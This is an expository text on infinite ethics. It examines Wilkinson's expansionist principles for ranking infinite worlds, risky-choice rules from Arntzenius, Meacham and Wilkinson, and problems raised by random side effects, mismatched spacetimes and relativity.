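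Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* (2024), illustrates the method with a pair of worlds from Vallentyne and Kagan. People live at regular intervals along an endless line. One world has a happy life at every place on the line at every time from 1 onwards, and the other has happy lives only at time 0. Both totals are infinite. But within a distance of 10 from the middle of the line at time 0, the first world has 148 happy lives and the second has 21. The gap widens as the distance grows, and the same eventually happens from every other starting point.

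### Three cases in which SE1 is silent

In a case called Christmas, a family celebrates at the same home every year, forever, and each celebration produces the same value. If one generation moved house, every later Christmas would take place at the new address, at the same time and with the same value. Compared with staying, moving changes the value by −1 at the old home and +1 at the new home every year.

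An expanding region centred on the old home reaches each year's −1 slightly before the matching +1, so its total alternates between −1 and 0. If the region is centred on the new home, its total alternates between +1 and 0. Neither world stays ahead and the two never stay equal, so SE1 does not rank them, even if the new home is only a millimetre away. Wilkinson finds this implausible, since intuitively the two worlds are equally good.

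Public Holiday involves a shift in time instead. A kingdom will last forever, and its queen is choosing between two dates, half a year apart, for a new annual holiday. The holiday is equally good on either date, except that a later start would make the first one slightly better, worth 1.01 instead of 1. Choosing the later date makes these differences:

| Time in years | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 | 2½ | … |
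|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −1 | +1.01 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | … |
| Running lead | −1 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.01 | … |

The later date takes a tiny lead every year and loses it again half a year later, so SE1 is silent here too.

The third case, Writing or Netflix, is the most serious problem for the principle because it resembles almost every choice people make. Rita can spend the next hour finishing a paper on ethics or watching television. If she finishes the paper, a policymaker will read it and increase aid funding, which will save *k* people from painful deaths. But either choice also has endless side effects. Wilkinson illustrates these with an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. If you help someone across a busy road, you briefly delay several drivers, who delay others. At least one of the people affected will conceive a child that evening, and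 a moment's delay means a different child is born, who changes other lives in turn.

In a talk on the same problem, Wilkinson adds that saving a life changes how mass moves around the Earth, and therefore the planet's path. The shift is about a metre after 170 million years but a billion kilometres after 300 million years.

Wilkinson models such effects as random differences *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃, …, one per unit of time. They are independent, share one probability distribution, and are as likely to be good as bad. After *n* units of time, the world in which Rita writes is ahead by *k* + *X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ. This sum is a random walk of a kind that Kai Lai Chung and Wolfgang Fuchs proved in 1951 keeps returning to zero with probability 1, so neither world stays ahead, however many lives Rita saves. Each choice would have about an even chance of turning out better over a long but finite future, but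 under SE1 that chance is zero for both over an infinite one.

### Adding up the area

Wilkinson's first idea was to measure the total length of the intervals over which each world leads. In Public Holiday both lengths are infinite, so this doesn't rank the two dates. The later date's lead is only about a hundredth as large as the earlier date's, and Wilkinson thinks it should count for about a hundredth as much. SE2 therefore multiplies each lead by how long it lasts, which gives the area between the two running totals.

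Write *D*(*r*) for the first world's lead within distance *r* of *P*. Under *SE2*, the first world is better if, from every *P*, the area

*A*(*R*) = ∫ (from 0 to *R*) *D*(*r*) d*r*

goes to +∞ as *R* increases. The two worlds are equally good if the area stays within fixed bounds from every *P*.

Wilkinson's main statement instead uses a sum that weights each lead by the distance until the next change. He gives the integral in a note. The integral is safer because it also covers worlds that differ at only finitely many positions. If you save five people instead of one, the lead eventually stays at 4, and the integral grows by 4 for each further unit of distance.

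Wilkinson says the sum must "diverge unconditionally". The areas have to be added in order of distance. The condition can't require the sum to diverge in every order, because in Public Holiday the small amounts by which the later date is better in some areas add up to infinity on their own.

After the first year, the later date leads by 0.01 for half of each year and trails by 0.99 for the other half. The area falls by 0.49 a year (0.495 − 0.005) without limit, so the earlier date is better. Wilkinson grants that this may seem counterintuitive but defends it by imagining a delay of a full year. That would remove one holiday, worth 1, and add 0.01 to another, which is clearly worse.

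The defence works for a half-year delay but not for every shorter one. If the delay is a fraction *f* of a year, the area changes by 0.01 − *f* each year, so a delay of more than about three and a half days makes the world worse and a shorter one makes it better. In effect, SE2 subtracts a loss proportional to the delay's length from the gain from a better first holiday, which seems sensible.

### Moving house under SE2

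Wilkinson thinks SE2 also implies that the two worlds in Christmas are equally good, because the intervals in which one world leads get shorter so quickly that their total length is finite. He doesn't show the calculation, and it gives a different result under ordinary distance.

Suppose the new home is a distance *a* away. From the old home at time 0, the Christmas of year *n* is at distance *n* if the family stays and √(*n*² + *a*²) if it moves. For large *n*, the gap between these distances is about *a*²/(2*n*). The gaps shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, like that of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The area therefore goes to −∞, which favours staying. From the new home, the same calculation with the signs reversed favours moving. Because the two starting points give opposite results, SE2, like SE1, cannot rank the options in the Christmas case.

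Wilkinson considers letting a single starting point settle such cases, as long as no other starting point contradicts it. A point halfway between the homes would then make the worlds equal under SE1. Wilkinson rejects this change because the resulting ranking is not transitive. The change wouldn't help SE2 anyway, since starting from one home gives the opposite ranking to starting from the other.

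A different measure of distance does help. Wilkinson allows for a family of measures of the form *dᵖ* = |Δ*x*|ᵖ + |Δ*t*|ᵖ, up to the choice of units. The verdict on Christmas depends on *p*, although Wilkinson holds that all these measures give the same verdicts in the three cases. The gap in year *n* is about *a*ᵖ/(*pn*ᵖ⁻¹), and the sum of these gaps is finite only if *p* is greater than 2. With *p* = 3, for instance, the sum is at most about 0.55*a*³, so the area stays bounded and the worlds are equally good. Ordinary distance, with *p* = 2, is the borderline case, and its sum is infinite. Square regions, which Askell has used, make the worlds equal even under SE1, but Wilkinson finds the choice of squares somewhat arbitrary. Choosing *p* to get the right answer about Christmas would be open to the same objection.

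SE2 also has trouble when one world's lead over another shrinks toward zero, the kind of case for which SBI1 needs its *k*. Suppose the values of two worlds on a line differ by 1, −1/2, −1/6, −1/12, … at successive positions. The differences sum to zero in any order, so the worlds should be equally good. But the first world's running lead is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, and the area under it is infinite, so SE2 ranks the first world as better.

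Dividing the area by the radius, which gives the average lead, would fix both problems. We could call one world better if its average lead eventually stays above some positive amount, and two worlds equally good if the average tends to zero. In Christmas the area grows so slowly that the average tends to zero from every starting point, even under ordinary distance, and it also tends to zero for the shrinking lead. In Public Holiday the average tends to −0.49, which agrees with Wilkinson's verdict.

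### Endless random effects under SE2

Neither SE2 nor the average lead helps Rita. Wilkinson argued that the probability that the area lies within any fixed bounds tends to zero, and inferred that the area is certain to go to plus or minus infinity, with even odds. The first claim is true, but the second doesn't follow. The first claim also holds for the running lead, since its typical size grows like √*n*, yet the lead keeps returning to zero, which is why SE1 gives no ranking.

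The area does the same on a larger scale. After *n* steps, it includes *X*₁ about *n* times, *X*₂ about *n* − 1 times, and so on. If each difference has a finite variance σ², the variance of the area is about σ²*n*³/3. The area divided by *n*^(3/2) therefore approaches a normal distribution centred on zero. The *k* lives contribute only *kn*, which becomes smaller relative to the typical size of the area as *n* grows. If each difference is +1 or −1 and *k* is 5, the lives contribute 50,000 after 10,000 steps, compared with a typical area of about 577,000. After a million steps, they contribute 5 million, compared with about 577 million.

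So at every late step, the area has a real chance of being far above zero and of being far below it, each. Whether such swings keep happening doesn't depend on any finite number of the differences. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, the probability that they continue forever is therefore either 0 or 1, and the normal limit rules out 0. With probability 1, then, the area keeps changing sign and SE2 doesn't rank the two worlds.

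No refinement of the formula can restore Wilkinson's even odds while keeping Finite Anonymity. Under that principle, reshuffling finitely many of the random differences can't change which world is better. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, the probability that one world is better than the other is therefore 0 or 1, if it is defined, so it can't be one half.

Suppose *k* is 0, as it might be for a trivial choice. By symmetry, each world has the same chance of being better, so the chance must be zero for both. The worlds can't be reliably equal either, because by Pareto, changing the value at a single position would break a tie. They are therefore incomparable with probability 1. A ranking based on an ultrafilter avoids this, but only because the set of outcomes it ranks higher has no well-defined probability. If trivial choices have effects like these, Wilkinson's weaker standard faces much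 the same obstacle that Zame and Lauwers found for complete rankings.

Wilkinson's later work doesn't resolve the problem. In the 2024 paper, Wilkinson restates SE2 unchanged and again uses it to treat shifted sequences as equally good, and in the talk Wilkinson repeated that the area is "guaranteed to diverge". In the abstract of a manuscript on chaotic effects, *Chaos, add infinitum*, Wilkinson holds that the problem can be overcome, but with "some peculiar implications about how aggregation works". A solution would have to reject one of the assumptions of the argument above, perhaps that the effects at different times are independent and equally variable. Tarsney and Wilkinson wrote in 2023 that they still hoped for a theory without very widespread incomparability, but that the correct theory was not yet clear.

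The gap affects decisions as well as the ranking of finished outcomes. In a finite world, Rita could ignore the random effects because they cancel out on average, and the *k* lives would still give her a reason to write. But Wilkinson points out in the talk that this averaging works only if the possible outcomes are comparable.

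## Risky choices and worlds with different spacetimes

Even a complete ranking of worlds would not tell us how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. Meacham explains why in *Too Much of a Good Thing*. Suppose you can have the second-best of three outcomes for certain, or toss a coin between the best and the worst. Although the ranking stays the same, you should toss the coin if the best is vastly better than the second-best and the worst only slightly worse, but not if the best is only slightly better and the worst vastly worse.

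Bostrom illustrates the problem with three infinite worlds:

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 10 | … |
| Worst | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

One act is certain to produce the middle-ranked of three worlds, and the other produces the best with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. SBI2 ranks the three worlds, but it doesn't determine how large *p* must be for the gamble to be worth taking.

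### Expected value at each location

Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, proposed comparing expected values instead of actual ones. For each option, you multiply the value at a location in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then add up the results. Doing this at every location turns the option into a single "expected world". You then compare the expected worlds over uniformly growing regions, as in SBI3. As Meacham states the rule, the better option must stay ahead by at least some fixed amount, for the same reason that SBI1 includes *k*.

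*On infinite ethics* gives an example with two lotteries. The first has an even chance of 1, 1, 1, 1, … or 1, 2, 3, 4, …. The second has an even chance of −1, 0, −1, 0, … or 1, 4, 9, 16, ….

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery, expected value | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | … |
| Second lottery, expected value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| Second lottery's running lead | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 7 | … |

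The second lottery is behind by 1 and then by 0.5, but it is ahead from the third location on and its lead keeps growing. Arntzenius's rule therefore ranks it as better.

The rule also implies that *p* must be 1, which answers Bostrom's question. With *p* = 0.99, the gamble's expected total is higher than the middle world's for roughly the first 330 locations and lower at all later ones. The best world is better than the middle one by an average of only about 1.7 units per location, whereas the average loss per location in the worst world grows without limit. Any chance of the worst world therefore eventually outweighs the possible gain.

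Rita's choice shows the proposal's appeal. The random side effects of writing have an expected value of zero at every location, so only the *k* lives she might save remain, and under the rule she should write. Applying the rule doesn't require ranking the final outcomes, which SE2 could not rank. But if the outcomes are incomparable with probability 1, the rule implies that she should write even though there is no chance that writing will turn out better.

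### Meacham's direct difference taking

Meacham keeps the expected values but drops the growing regions, partly because of a case called Population Density. In this case, you can house infinitely many people either in cubes one metre wide, where each has a miserable life worth 1/1000, or in cubes one kilometre wide, where each has an idyllic life worth 1,000. Everyone is a million times better off in the large cubes. But a large cube takes up a billion times as much space, so the small cubes have a thousand times more value per cubic metre, and Arntzenius's rule requires you to choose them.

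The growing regions can also leave out some value. Suppose someone wants to be remembered forever, and will be. No finite region contains the satisfaction of that desire, so the rule never counts it.

Meacham's alternative, direct difference taking, works with whatever contributes value, such as a life or a moment of pleasure. You pair each contribution in one outcome with its counterpart in the others, or with zero if it has none. You then subtract the expected values and add up the differences. An act is impermissible if some alternative does better whatever order you add the differences in. In effect, this is SBI1 applied to expected values.

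In one of Meacham's examples, infinitely many babies each have candy worth 2. You could gamble all of it for a one-third chance that every baby has candy worth 3 and a two-thirds chance that every baby has candy worth 1. The gamble lowers the expected value for each baby by 1/3, to 5/3, so it is impermissible.

A drawback of direct difference taking is that it ignores patterns in space. Suppose babies stand in an endless line, and you can either give 9 to each baby on the right half and nothing to the others, or give 1 to every baby. Arntzenius's rule requires the first option, but requires the second if the 9 is reduced to 1.1. Direct difference taking permits both options in both cases, because each option brings infinite gains and infinite losses relative to the other. Meacham replies that our intuitions about this case assume that the two halves of the line contain equally many babies,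 which one can reasonably question when both are infinite.

A less obvious problem is that the verdict can depend on how finely you divide up value. If the babies' values are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, …, the total depends on the order, so the rule permits either leaving them as they are or giving everyone 0. If each contribution instead comes from a pair of babies, the contributions are 1/2, 1/12, 1/30, …, which add up to about 0.69 in any order, so leaving the babies alone is obligatory. Meacham says that the moral theory has to specify what the contributions are. That is fair, but it means that the theory has to include an answer to a question that makes no difference in finite cases.

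### A gamble with only bad outcomes

Both rules start by averaging at each location. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, argues that this is a mistake, using a case called Egregious Energy. A new energy source will bring a short period of benefits followed by endless, slowly fading pollution. It is uncertain when the benefits will start, but the later they start, the longer they last. Compared with not using the source, the possible results are:

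| Location | 1 | 2–3 | 4–7 | 8–15 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| Probability 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| Probability 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Expected value | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | … |

The numbers are values per location. Each of the infinitely many columns of losses adds up to −1, so every possible outcome is infinitely worse than not using the source. Yet the expected value is positive at every location, and these values add up to 2. Under a rule that averages location by location, using the energy source is therefore better, although it is certain to make the world worse.

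Wilkinson finds this unacceptable because a decision rule should help bring about better outcomes. A second, stronger argument is that the recommendation can depend on something other than how good the outcomes are. If you move the gains in each outcome to later locations, they cancel some of the losses there. In the first row, the 2 would cancel the losses at locations 2 to 7. The resulting worlds are exactly as good as before by ordinary addition of gains and losses, but no location now has a positive expected value, so the recommendation flips.

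Meacham's paper assumes finitely many possible states, and the conflict can't arise under that assumption. If one option is ahead in each of finitely many outcomes once the region is large enough, then some region is large enough for all of them, and the option is also ahead on average. In Egregious Energy, however large the region, there are outcomes in which the losses have not yet caught up. The objection therefore applies only when there are infinitely many possible states, but even an ordinary question, such as how long something will take, can have infinitely many possible answers.

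Wilkinson's own rule, Expectations of Differences 1 (ED1), reverses the order of the two steps. It takes one possible world as a baseline, adds up each world's differences from it across all locations, and then averages over the outcomes. Suppose a gamble gives an even chance of 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, … or 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …, and the alternative is 1 everywhere. If the gamble's worse result is the baseline, its better result is worth 5 and the alternative is worth 2. The gamble averages 2.5, so it is better than the alternative. In Egregious Energy, every outcome of using the energy source is worth minus infinity compared with not using it, so using it is worse under ED1.

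ED1 does not rank the options when a gamble's possible worlds differ by infinite amounts in both directions from every baseline, or when the infinite amounts don't fall on opposite sides of the choice. A stronger rule, ED2, compares the sizes of the steps between worlds. For example, suppose one option is an even chance of 3 everywhere or 0 everywhere, and the other is a certainty of 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The step from the world of 0s to the certain world is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and the step from the certain world to the world of 3s is 2, 3, 2, 3, …, which is more than twice as large. If the world of 0s is worth 0 and the certain world is worth 1, the world of 3s is worth more than 3. The gamble is then worth more than 1.5, so it is better than the certain world.

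How much ED2 can compare depends on the ranking of worlds used with it. Suppose the 3s are replaced with 2s, and their probability is slightly less than one half, say 49%. The second step is then 1, 2, 1, 2, …, and the gamble is better only if this step is worth more than about 1.04 times the first. Simple addition of gains and losses can't establish that, because the second step is smaller than the scaled first step (1.04, 0, 1.04, 0, …) at every odd location and larger at every even one. A ranking based on growing regions can, because the second step averages 1.5 per location and the first averages 0.5. With such a ranking, the gamble is better whenever the chance of the 2s is above one quarter.

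Wilkinson derives ED2 from four principles. One of them, stochastic dominance, holds that an option is at least as good as another if, for every possible world, it is at least as likely to produce a world at least that good. But accepting ED1 or ED2 means giving up the principle that an option is better if it improves the expected value at every location, since the energy source does so. It also means giving up Arntzenius's advice to Rita. Wilkinson expected ED2, combined with SE2, to cover almost every realistic decision, but it can't if endless random effects leave the outcomes incomparable.

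The required expected values may not exist either. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the evidence about humanity's future supports a probability distribution so spread out that its average is undefined, and that expected value theory therefore needs a new extension, even for someone who thinks infinite value is impossible. ED1 is exposed to this problem because it averages over whole worlds. Arntzenius's rule avoids it if a bounded region can hold only a limited amount of value, since a bounded quantity always has an average.

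### Matching locations

All these rules require a way to determine which locations in different outcomes count as the same. Wilkinson's method identifies a future position by its distances from points in the shared past. It relies on an agent being able to affect only the causal future, the part of spacetime that a signal from the agent could reach at or below the speed of light.

Positions in two outcomes may not match one to one if the options move matter around, because matter curves spacetime in general relativity and so changes distances. A position in one outcome might then have several counterparts in the other, or none. Wilkinson would add up the values of several counterparts and count a missing one as zero. The comparison needs only the total in each region, and the centre of each region can be a point in the past that the outcomes share.

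But you may not know what the shared past is like. Meacham points out that physicists once had to consider both Newtonian spacetime, which has separate distances in space and time, and the spacetime of special relativity, which doesn't. No region in one has the same size as a region in the other. *On infinite ethics* gives another example, a choice between creating one immortal person in a finite space and creating an infinite line of people in a universe that lasts one day. Any way of matching days in the first world with people in the second seems arbitrary.

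Carlsmith's essay shows how this affects lotteries. Let A and B be two kinds of spacetime that can't be matched:

| Lottery | 99% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, with −1 everywhere | B, with 2 everywhere |
| Second | A, with 2 everywhere | B, with −1 everywhere |

The second lottery looks better, but neither has an expected world. Meacham considers letting regions grow independently in each kind of spacetime. If the regions contain *a* locations in A and *b* in B, the second lottery's lead is 3(0.99*a* − 0.01*b*). This is negative whenever *b* is more than 99 times *a*, and nothing determines how fast the regions grow relative to each other, so the lotteries remain unranked. Even if the chance of B is reduced to one in a million, the lead is still negative when *b* is more than about a million times *a*.

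Direct difference taking does better if the same people exist in A and B, with one life each. Each person's expected value is then −0.97 in the first lottery and 1.97 in the second, so the second is better. If different people exist in A and B, there are infinite gains and infinite losses again, and both lotteries are permissible. ED1 and ED2 don't apply, because they require every possible world to have the same locations.

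Defenders can reply that such choices are rare in practice. Carlsmith disagrees because he thinks any reasonable person should give some probability to spacetimes that can't be matched. The reply works better when the options rank the same way within each spacetime and the choice doesn't affect how likely each spacetime is, because the relative rates of growth then make no difference.

Even a single spacetime can have parts so separated that a region growing in one never reaches another, as in Bostrom's example of two stretches infinitely far apart. Meacham suggests requiring the starting region to include some of every part. This gives the expected verdict in Bostrom's case, because the region then includes some of the stretch where the first world is better at every position. The requirement fails if there are infinitely many separate parts, because a finite starting region would have to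 include ever smaller pieces of them, and expanding it by even a centimetre around each piece would make its volume infinite.

### Observers in motion

Cain noticed that, given relativity, Vallentyne's 1993 rule can rank the same act differently for different observers, even where the locations match. Suppose an act will cause two endless sequences of events, one good and one bad. The good events are worth 1 each. The first bad event is worth −1/2 and every later one −1. For one observer, each good event happens at the same time as the bad event with the same number, so the running total is always 1/2 and the act is better than doing nothing. For an observer moving at a different velocity, the first bad event happens alone, and each good event then coincides with the next bad one. The running total is always −1/2, so the act is worse than doing nothing. According to relativity, neither observer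 is mistaken about which events are simultaneous.

Expansionism has the same problem because its regions extend through both space and time. In a case from Wilkinson, a civilisation on the planet Erid will last forever, with happy people born at regular intervals. If you visit, your spacecraft will leave the planet drifting slightly, with no effect on anyone's welfare. The drift puts each birth further from the starting point, so an expanding region reaches it later. With one birth a year and a drift of 1% of the speed of light, after 20,000 years the region contains about one birth fewer than it would without the drift, and the shortfall keeps growing. SE1 therefore ranks the drifting world as worse. But the people on the drifting planet can equally well regard themselves as at rest, and if they draw the regions, SE1 ranks their world as better.

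If each agent used their own velocity, you could make an outcome better by speeding up. If all velocities had to agree, the two worlds would be unranked. Arntzenius discussed a third option, suggested by Cian Dorr, which uses the region between an earlier and a later point in spacetime. This region contains everything that a light signal from the earlier point could reach in time to return to the later one. All observers agree on the region once the two points are given, but they disagree about which pairs of points are in the same place, so the choice of points favours one velocity.

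Arntzenius also considered the spacetime interval, which is the same for all observers. In one dimension of space, with distance measured in units that light crosses in one unit of time, it is

*s*² = Δ*x*² − Δ*t*².

The difficulty is that the interval *s* is zero all along the path of a light signal. A region containing every point within a small interval of its centre therefore extends to infinity and can contain infinite value.

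### Wilkinson's relativistic rule

Wilkinson's solution, Relativistic Spatiotemporal Expansionism (RSE), places the centre in the agent's past. Suppose the centre is one unit of time before the agent sends a light signal. After a further time *t*, the signal's interval from the centre is *t*² − (*t* + 1)² = −(2*t* + 1). A region that includes intervals of magnitude up to 21 therefore contains only the first 10 units of the signal's path. In general, such a region contains only a finite volume of the agent's causal future, so the difference between the options within it is finite.

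*RSE* ranks the first of two worlds as better if, from some starting point, its lead within |*s*²| ≤ *r* is finite and positive for all sufficiently large *r*, and there is no starting point from which its lead is finite and negative for all sufficiently large *r*. The worlds are equally good if the lead stays at zero from some starting point and doesn't stay positive or negative from any other.

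For curved spacetime, Wilkinson replaces *s* with the corresponding measure of distance. This method works for the spacetime around a single massive body, and Wilkinson conjectures that it works in most realistic spacetimes, though perhaps not in those where a path can loop back into its own past.

Wilkinson's main example compares two worlds in which one unit of value arises per unit of time along the path of a light signal, which goes right in one world and left in the other. If we expand from a centre directly in the agent's past, the two sequences of value cancel exactly, and Wilkinson concludes that the worlds are equally good. Wilkinson holds that other centres in the agent's past give the same result apart from ever shorter deviations, but the calculation doesn't support this.

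If the centre is two units before the agent and one unit to the right, the *n*th event on the right is at *s*² = (*n* − 1)² − (*n* + 2)² = −(6*n* + 3), and the *n*th event on the left is at *s*² = (*n* + 1)² − (*n* + 2)² = −(2*n* + 3). A region with *r* = 63 includes 10 events on the right and 30 on the left, and the gap keeps growing as *r* increases. The leftward world therefore stays ahead from this centre, but the rightward world stays ahead from the centre's mirror image, so RSE does not rank the two worlds.

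The same happens with Erid. At four fifths of the speed of light, a centre three years back along the stationary planet's path keeps the drifting world at least one birth behind forever, and a centre three years back along the drifting planet's path does the reverse. At lower speeds, the centre has to be further back. Adding up the area, as in SE2, doesn't help in either case, because the leads don't shrink. The problem arises because a centre in the past and the agent's present position together determine a velocity, namely the velocity needed to travel from the centre to the agent. RSE therefore brings back the dependence on velocity that Wilkinson objected to in Dorr's regions.
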